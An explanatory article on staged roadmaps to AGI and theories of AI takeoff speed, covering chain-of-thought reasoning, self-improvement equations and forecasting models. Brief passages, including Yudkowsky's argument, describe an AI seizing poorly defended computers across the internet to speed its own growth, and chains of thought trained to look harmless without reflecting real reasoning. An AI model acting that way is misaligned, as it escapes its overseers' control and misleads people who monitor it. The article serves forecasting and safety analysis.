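# Staged roadmaps to AGI, from chain-of-thought reasoning to self-improvement, and how they compare with takeoff models

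## The stages of the roadmap and the question of speed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. AI companies and forecasters often describe the path to AGI as a staged roadmap, a list of capabilities they expect to appear in order. In a common four-stage version, models first reason in written steps, then act for hours or days with software tools, then go on learning after their release, and finally do the work of improving AI. In a separate body of theory, researchers try to estimate the length of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The two subjects overlap at the stage where AI begins to improve AI, and people often argue about them as if they were one.

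### What a language model does

Nearly all the systems on the roadmap contain a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The weights are arbitrary at the start of training, so the network's first guesses about how a text continues are worthless. A training algorithm compares each guess with the real continuation, adjusts the weights so that the guess would have been slightly better, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this first phase, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

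In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human raters or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

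Unlike training, inference (using the model to turn a user's text into output) leaves the weights unchanged. A model may adapt well to twenty corrections in one conversation because they are part of the text it is continuing, but they are not stored in its weights. Developers can train the model again later, and a product can store notes for it to look up, but the model itself does not keep learning as people use it.

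### One task through four stages

Suppose a research team has a program that trains small models, and a full run takes ten days. Someone gives the code to a language model and asks for a faster version. A model from before the reasoning stage starts answering immediately and suggests what people on programming forums usually suggest, perhaps a less precise number format. The advice may be good, but the model has used no more computation to produce it than it would for any other answer of the same length.

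A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps towards a solution, before it answers. Each step joins the text that the model is continuing, so later steps can build on earlier ones or reject them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. Without reasoning, a model answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

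Given the training code, a reasoning model might work out that each training step takes 1.0 second and that the chips seem to sit idle for 0.4 seconds of it while data load from disk. It might then conclude that loading the next batch during the calculation would cut the step to 0.6 seconds and the ten-day run to six days. This answer is better, but it takes more computing power at the time of use. It is still a guess, because the model inferred the 0.4 seconds from the code and nobody has timed anything.

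An agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results, can time the program. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the "scaffolding") runs it and adds the outcome to the text, and the model continues from there. In the example, the agent finds that the wait for data is only 0.1 seconds and that most of the delay comes from the chips exchanging results. So it drops the first plan and rewrites the code for that exchange. This breaks something, and the agent reads the error message and fixes it. Then it trains one small model with the old code and another with the new to check that the faster version still learns as well.

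That might take an afternoon, and the length is what makes it hard. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, completes a hundred-step job only 37% of the time. By late 2026, agents could work for much longer than an afternoon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every line.

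When the team begins a new project a month later, the agent starts from nothing and may well chase the same false lead about the disk. A saved note would help, but continual learning would help more. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. An agent capable of it would start the new project with a better sense of where this team's code tends to be slow, including things it had never written down, as an engineer does after a year in the job. Preserving earlier abilities is difficult because the same weights serve many abilities at once, so training on recent experience can damage old skills. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

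People also disagree about what counts as continual learning. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind analysis by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that some people use the term for any reuse of stored data, even if the model's weights don't change. By that standard, an ordinary product with a memory feature has continual learning. The paper nonetheless lists continual learning among the things researchers are still trying to add before AI reaches human level.

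A model that makes training faster is already doing a modest kind of AI research. In the last stage, AI would also take over the rest of the researcher's job: deciding that training speed is the problem worth attacking, inventing methods, choosing experiments and judging the results. If this work yields a better model, and that model is more productive at finding the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) uses the same criterion. A gain has to strengthen the capacity for further gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify.

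Suppose the agent cuts the ten-day run to eight. The team trains its next model with the faster code, but that model is no better at speeding up code than the last one. The team then saves two days on every later run but gains no further speed. If the next model instead finds a larger saving, or finds one sooner, each improvement has begun to speed up the next. Wen concludes that existing systems achieve something like this in limited settings, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. The wider job of the researcher was also still out of reach in September 2026, at least by Anthropic's own account. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

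The example gives some reason to doubt that the order of the stages is fixed. Acting over many steps does depend on reasoning, because an agent has to plan. But a model with frozen weights can improve the code that trains its successor, and the successor keeps the gain. Continual learning in the individual model may help with that, but it isn't required. Genewein and colleagues count automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design as weak forms of recursive improvement, and some of that work is older than reasoning models. Roadmaps also differ in which stages they include. OpenAI's five levels of 2024, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, have no separate level for continual learning.

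### AGI and superintelligence

Where AGI falls among these stages depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than "nearly all cognitive tasks". A system could meet this definition and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, since current models already are.

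Some prominent uses of the term "AGI" come with no definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both statements are therefore hard to confirm or refute.

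Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans, or than large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go is not superintelligent, because it does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues use the more demanding standard, which compares AI with organisations. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited technology could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence to solve it.

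### The same order at different speeds

The order of capabilities in a roadmap doesn't determine the rate of change in a takeoff model, or vice versa. The invented timelines below all start on the same day and pass the same milestones in the same order.

| Milestone | Quick throughout | Slow throughout | Slow, then quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reason reliably in writing | Start | Start | Start |
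| Agents finish month-long projects | 8 months | 7 years | 12 years |
| Models keep learning after release | 14 months | 14 years | 22 years |
| AI matches human AI researchers | 19 months | 22 years | 29 years |
| Superintelligence | 2 years | 30 years | 30 years |

A forecast that gave only the order of the stages would be right in every case, but the cases differ greatly for a government trying to prepare. The interval between AI that matches human researchers and superintelligence is five months if progress is quick throughout and eight years if it is slow throughout. In the last column, it is one year, at the end of a thirty-year wait. A fast takeoff can therefore follow slow progress to human-level AI, so slow progress through the early stages is weak evidence about the speed of the final one.

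Forecasters also change their dates for a milestone without changing its definition. The forecasting group AI Futures uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the previous update and with the definition unchanged.

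### Effective compute

Estimates of the rate of progress usually start from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Halving the calculations a program needs for the same result counts as much as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, drawn from roughly the past decade or longer: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms.

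1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. The factor for algorithms is the least familiar of the three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates it with a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training the same model in 2024 would take about 1,000.

Tenfold growth a year compounds to a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten, so small disagreements about the factors matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of sixfold a year for algorithms, which would raise the annual product to 22.5. If spending on hardware stopped growing, the annual product would fall to 4.5. Growth over a decade would still be about 3.4-millionfold, but that is roughly three thousand times less than ten-billionfold.

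In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use growth in computing power to estimate growth in AI labour. They multiply tenfold yearly growth in effective compute for training by 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute for running models to get 25-fold yearly growth in the thinking that AI can supply. The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. This comparison measures the amount of labour but not what it achieves. Human researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips, and Genewein and colleagues stress that digital researchers would too, however fast they were.

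Another unknown is how capability responds to effective compute. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, three years of tenfold annual growth bring three equal steps, and progress looks steady. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, the same three years bring a thousandfold gain. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between. Bengio and colleagues likewise find a plateau, a continuation of current rates and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030.

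The last stage of the roadmap, self-improvement, could speed up progress by increasing the yearly gain from algorithms. Human researchers produced most of that threefold gain. If AI doubled the pace of their work, one year would bring two years' worth of improvement, a ninefold gain (3 × 3), and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Some of the extra compute could then be used to develop AI that is better at research. Takeoff models are used to estimate whether this loop would accelerate, or slow down because the remaining ideas get harder to find.

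Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether the roadmap's stages are distinct capabilities that arrive in the stated order or convenient names for gradual change, and whether reaching one stage brings the next one sooner. Reports of higher productivity are a start, but they need careful reading. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, mentioned a fourfold productivity gain among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this straightforwardly to mean that the company would be indifferent between its current position and one in which every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour on the clock. According to the rest of the title, such a gain would call for radically shorter timelines. Even then, four times the labour might not produce four times the progress, since experiments would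 still be limited by the same supply of chips.

Better evidence would be algorithms or capabilities that improve faster after a stage arrives, by more than extra chips and staff can explain. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that its model's ability to accelerate the company's own research was in line with current trends.

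## Theories of fast and slow takeoff, 1965 to 2023

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is older than any system on the roadmap. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass people and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

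### Good's intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's definition guarantees that the first machine can design a better one, but not that each generation will improve on the last by as much, or as quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, and Good had no way to measure whether they would.

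The mathematician John von Neumann had raised a similar problem in the late 1940s, when he studied machines that build other machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but those above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become explosive. Many later arguments about takeoff concern whether AI has a threshold like this, and whether one developer could cross it alone.

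### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated both questions in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each better tool to work on the rest, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart's team, which had come close to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.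 Hanson explained that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team had the big ideas early, but those ideas did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop lacked the most important step, because better software helped the team's members without redesigning their brains, even though the team's progress depended mostly on them. He saw the same pattern throughout history. Evolution produced cats and butterflies without much changing how evolution works, and science produced new technology without redesigning scientists' brains. In his view, an AI able to rewrite its own design would be the first optimiser with no such fixed part.

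In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this with investing in bonds. Someone who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so total earnings y grow linearly, y = m·t. Someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially. He expected self-improving AI to involve a chain of such loops, which would either soon stop yielding further improvements or "go FOOM". A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

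The bond equation does not support that conclusion by itself. One reader pointed out under the post that m can take any value, so the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual course when he also said nobody could predict it quantitatively. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales occupy a narrow band among all possible ones, so a process with no reason to fall in that band probably wouldn't. The reader answered that AI did have a reason to fall in it, at least at first, because people would be improving it and building its parts.

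Yudkowsky also gave reasons for a sudden jump that do not depend on self-improvement. An AI that would need fifty years to make its planned changes might take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent a great deal of computing power. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as effective, fifty years of work would take five. He expected another jump when AI came to understand AI theory as well as human researchers do.

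Hanson was not persuaded. He estimated that an AI would have to double its capability about sixty times to go from unimportant to world-dominating in a week. He argued that economies contain many loops in which one improvement speeds up another, but that these loops usually add up to steady exponential growth. Such mutual improvement had lastingly changed the world economy's growth rate only three times. An AI's loop would have to be much stronger than everything holding it back, and the ability to rewrite itself would not be enough for it to work out which changes to make.

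Part of this disagreement was smaller than it looked. Yudkowsky replied that he expected it to take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson thought two years might give the rest of the world a year to find and destroy the AI, but Yudkowsky thought a project could keep itself secure for that long.

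The remaining dispute was about how far one project could get ahead. Hanson listed conditions that affect the size of a lead. Information leaks, shared technical standards and dependence on suppliers help rivals keep up, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices can leave them far behind. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought fast reuse of this kind had enabled humans to dominate other animals, and that its absence explained why Engelbart's team had not gone further.

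### The feedback equation

Neither side had a measured estimate of the returns on self-improvement. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which Yudkowsky framed it as a question about growth when a mind reinvests its abilities in improving itself. A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed it as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence*:

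rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but after a point Bostrom called the "crossover", the system itself supplies most of it. If recalcitrance then stays constant while effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, as it would with no feedback.

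The ratio puts Good's problem clearly but cannot solve it, because it contains no rule for how recalcitrance changes. An equation from the economics of research supplies one:

(dA/dt)/A = c·L^λ·A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side is A's growth rate. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice the labour produces twice the progress, while at lower values some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each time A doubles, the next percentage gain takes twice as much effort.

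Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into c, gives

(dA/dt)/A = c·A^(λ−β)

The sign of the exponent depends on the ratio r = λ/β. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises. When r equals 1, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

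Researchers can try to measure the same ratio, r. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated r at roughly 1.25 for software, using data he considered shaky.

To see how much r matters, take λ = 1 and suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The time needed for a doubling is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. At r = 2, β is 0.5 and the factor is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, then 4.2. Even an endless series of them has a finite sum:

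12 / (1 − 0.7071) ≈ 41 months

At r = 0.5, β is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last: one year, then two, four and eight. The table gives the total time needed for a given gain.

| Gain in software efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 3 years | 2 years | 20 months |
| 8-fold | 7 years | 3 years | 26 months |
| 32-fold | 31 years | 5 years | 34 months |
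| 1,024-fold | 1,023 years | 10 years | 40 months |

The columns look the same in the first year. Even an eightfold gain arrives only ten months apart for r = 1 and r = 2.

Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea's use in discussions of AI self-improvement to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. No real system can reach infinity, so at r = 2 the equation must stop being true within 41 months. The number of doublings software can go through before then matters more than the timing. Five doublings would be a large but finite gain, roughly equal to three years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate of threefold a year.

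λ also has an effect of its own. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the series sums to about 75 months instead of 41. So r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply.

The equation predicts progress that is too fast because it omits three things. It has no term for the computing power that experiments need. It has no delay for training a new model, although large training runs take weeks or months and the tenth doubling at r = 2 would take only 16 days. It also holds r constant, whereas in practice r would probably fall as software approached the best that the hardware allows. Other omissions make the predicted progress too slow. The equation counts AI researchers without allowing for their becoming better at research, and it holds the supply of chips fixed.

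### Thorstad's objection to sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that growth will accelerate for long enough to carry AI far beyond people is extraordinary, and that its defenders have not supplied evidence to match. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A process with many parts can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part. Physics limits how small and fast chips can become. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

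His example of ideas getting harder to find is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Over those four decades or so, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of 1, so even severe diminishing returns can leave room for acceleration. Davidson also arrived at about five when he compared spending on hardware research with the computing power that a dollar buys. However, hardware cannot follow the feedback equation closely, because better chips have to be made in factories.

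Even if performance gains are linear, with each doubling of software efficiency adding the same amount, AI at r = 2 still makes those gains at ever shorter intervals. The gains may be too small to matter much, though, depending on how many doublings remain.

Thorstad's case is strongest on how long the acceleration would last. If r is above 1 today, the loop would accelerate at the start, but it might not keep accelerating through twenty doublings. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that physical limits exist, but argued that limits far above the human brain would not change his prediction. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect friction to bend the growth curve into an S shape, but consider it unknown where the curve would bend for automated AI research. Their view allows for either a short burst of acceleration or a complete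 explosion, which would have very different consequences.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Hanson had expected detailed computer copies of human brains to play a large part in the future economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his position became less relevant because machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, became the leading defender of gradual takeoff.

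*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) replaced durations with a test based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Slow takeoff in this sense would be the fastest growth in history. It is very different from the slow takeoff in Bostrom's book, which, as AI Impacts summarises it, lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom's moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

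Christiano argues that people usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology before the full version, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. Large effects should therefore come before the largest ones. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he judged that this reasoning has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

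A slow takeoff can therefore bring disruption earlier than a fast one. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, the economy of 2038 might look quite ordinary before a fast takeoff, but in a slow one output would already have been growing rapidly for years, and governments and armies would have been reacting to powerful AI all that time. Christiano concluded that plans for AGI should assume a world already in turmoil.

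Yudkowsky rejected both the argument and this way of presenting it when the two debated in 2021. He said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they don't necessarily expect the disruption to come any sooner. He also thought that a precursor could contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to do so but had no practical use. Chimpanzees are biologically very close to humans, but they have not developed even part of a space programme.

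A central disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky was over what the chimpanzee comparison shows. Christiano thought it showed only that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so this ability could appear abruptly as a by-product, whereas AI developers work directly towards usefulness and would notice and sell each improvement. Yudkowsky thought it showed that small changes to a mind can unlock a very wide range of abilities, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change as evolution did. The history of ordinary inventions favours Christiano, but few of those inventions could themselves invent things. Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay.

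Output is also an awkward measure of takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest doesn't grow. Total output grows by 9% in the first year and 83% in the second, and in the third it multiplies more than fivefold. Total output seems to leap even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout. Regulation and slow adoption can further delay AI's effect on output. A set of slides on Davidson's approach, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, therefore separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact.

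### Davidson's model of automation from 20% to 100%

Davidson measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable if automating it would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave them priority, and there is enough computing power to run all the AI workers. Takeoff begins when the share reaches 20% and ends at 100%. It covers the approach to AGI, whereas Bostrom's takeoff starts at about human level. Davidson chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, and the world might already have changed profoundly by 50%. He estimates that AI at the 20% point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

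Davidson's calculation uses a distance and a speed, like one for a journey. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His best guess was 10,000-fold, but he found anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. Language models suggested a long distance. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that AI might need two more jumps of that size to get from 20% to 100%. Brains suggested a shorter distance, since fairly modest differences in size seem to go with large differences in ability.

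To estimate the speed of takeoff, he first left out any help from AI. Growing investment and better algorithms would raise effective compute about 10,000-fold in eight years, or in twelve once he treated delays and bottlenecks more carefully. When he let AI contribute to research and the wider economy, the estimate fell to five years. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible. The median was about three years, with a tenth of runs below ten months and a tenth above twelve and a half years.

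In Davidson's account, AI speeds up progress considerably well before it can do everything, whereas in Good's, machines start to do so once they surpass people. If AI automates half of all research tasks, the human researchers move to the other half, which then has twice as many people per task. Research output doubles, provided AI at least keeps pace on its own half. With a very large supply of AI labour, output rises further, but only to about eight times the original level on Davidson's best guess, because it is limited by the tasks that still need humans. Once AI can do those too, this limit disappears, although equipment and experiments can still impose others.

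In the model, early AGI and fast takeoff also tend to go together. If AGI takes relatively little effective compute, developers need a smaller increase to reach it, and they can get much of that increase by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Davidson used a simpler argument for the step from AGI to superintelligence. Software efficiency was doubling about once a year, and AGI would multiply research effort more than tenfold, so he expected this step to take less than a year.

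These results depend heavily on a distance that nobody has measured, and the evidence supports values that span many orders of magnitude. Davidson also assumed that capability rises continuously with research effort and that developers could reach AGI by scaling up and refining existing methods. He left out delays in deploying AI. When he used his judgement to adjust the results for such omissions, his median stayed at three years but the range widened, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

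A single history can fall into different categories under the three definitions. Suppose AI takes three years to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, and another eight months to reach superintelligence. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, and it would be close to Davidson's median. Christiano would need to know how quickly businesses had put the AI to work.

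### The stages in between

None of these theories contains anything like the four-stage roadmap. Good's account starts with a machine that surpasses people and continues with its successors, but specifies no earlier stages. Yudkowsky's main milestone is the point at which AI understands AI theory. Bostrom's crossover marks who is doing the work of improving the system, without specifying what the system can do. Christiano's argument depends on intermediate systems with large effects, but his definition identifies them only by the growth they cause.

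A classification that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2015 comes closer to a list of stages. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, there are three kinds of self-modification: a program may change its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do; improve its performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns; or improve its ability to improve. The classification does not cover whether an AI would need to reason in writing, act for days or learn on the job before it reached the third kind. In 2008, one reader of *Hard Takeoff* suggested that people might add cognitive skills to AI one at a time, and that self-improvement would then start more gently.

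Davidson's model is the most useful for the period before AGI because it gives a level of automation at every point. In a hint of the later interest in long tasks, Davidson considered the possibility that AI could learn a fifth of cognitive tasks from examples that take seconds to think through, while the rest required examples that take months. The gap in effective compute would then be more than 100,000-fold. But his model doesn't represent reasoning, agency or continual learning separately. It treats any new training method as an increase in effective compute, so a discovery that let AI work through a problem before answering would be modeled the same way as more chips.

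## Reasoning models and the first ladders to AGI, 2022 to 2024

The first stage of the roadmap began with a change in how people prompted language models. People already put a few solved examples at the top of a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they wanted. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google also wrote out the working in each example, and the model then wrote out its own working for the new problem.

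In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. A model shown example problems with only their answers answered 27. When the examples also showed the working, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got 9. On a large set of school math problems, worked examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's biggest model at the time, from 18% to 57% without any change to its weights. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working, which often made their answers worse.

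Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the same set of problems from 10% to 41%.

### Why written steps raise accuracy

A language model produces text in fragments called tokens and does about the same amount of computation for each. For each token, the data pass once through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do in sequence. A model that starts its reply with the answer has to do all the work in one pass, but if it first writes 500 tokens of working, it gets 500 more passes, each of which can build on results already in the text.

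Wei's team tested whether the extra passes alone were enough. They had a model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, then answer. It scored no better than a model that answered at once. Giving the answer before the working didn't improve the score either. The benefit therefore depended on having useful intermediate results before the answer.

A model that writes out its steps can also correct its mistakes. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will reach the right answer in about 60% of attempts. If it rereads its work and corrects half of its mistakes, each step is right 97.5% of the time, and the success rate rises to about 78%.

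Another way to use more computation is to have a model solve the same problem repeatedly. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had PaLM attempt each grade-school math problem 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised its accuracy from about 57% to 74%. This works because correct attempts all give the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to give many different answers. The method fails when the model reaches one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

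### From a prompting trick to a trained skill

Prompting could only draw out reasoning that a model had learned from its training text. Developers had also trained their models to produce answers that people liked, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this training also pushed the written steps to look helpful and harmless. A chain of thought could look sensible without contributing much to the answer.

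In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method for directly training models to write out their reasoning. A model attempts a set of questions with known answers, writing out its reasoning for each. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, they show the model the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. They then train the original model on this text and have the trained model attempt the questions again. On a test of common sense, a model with 6 billion weights rose from 37% to 72.5%, nearly matching a model thirty times its size that had trained on the answers alone.

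STaR already contains a feedback loop. A better model solves more of the questions, which gives it more examples to learn from. But the set of questions is fixed, so the model eventually learns all it can from them, and the researchers stopped the loop when the scores levelled off. STaR doesn't supply new questions or improve the training method, so it falls well short of recursive self-improvement.

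Reinforcement learning made the approach work at a much larger scale. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the first convincing results came in mid-2023 from a project called "RLSlow". After seeing them, he believed OpenAI could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its model R1, along with the model's weights, in January 2025.

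### One round of training

Suppose the training set contains this question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. Both counts include the 66 numbers divisible by both 3 and 5, so subtracting 66 twice gives the answer, 333 + 200 − 132 = 401.

The model makes 16 attempts, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. Five don't subtract the overlap and get 533. Seven subtract it once and get 467. The other four get 401. One of these first reaches 467, then goes back to the words "but not by both" and subtracts 66 again.

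A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It doesn't read the reasoning. DeepSeek's method then compares each score with the others for the same question:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how far the weights move in one round, because 16 attempts are a noisy sample.

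One round of training barely changes the model. But checking the exact wording helps with many questions, so training rewards the habit repeatedly over thousands of rounds. It also rewards lucky guesses and foolish steps in attempts that later recover, but neither leads to correct answers consistently enough to become a habit. Before training, a vote among the attempts would have given 467. Because training uses an answer key instead, it can strengthen a method that most of the attempts did not use.

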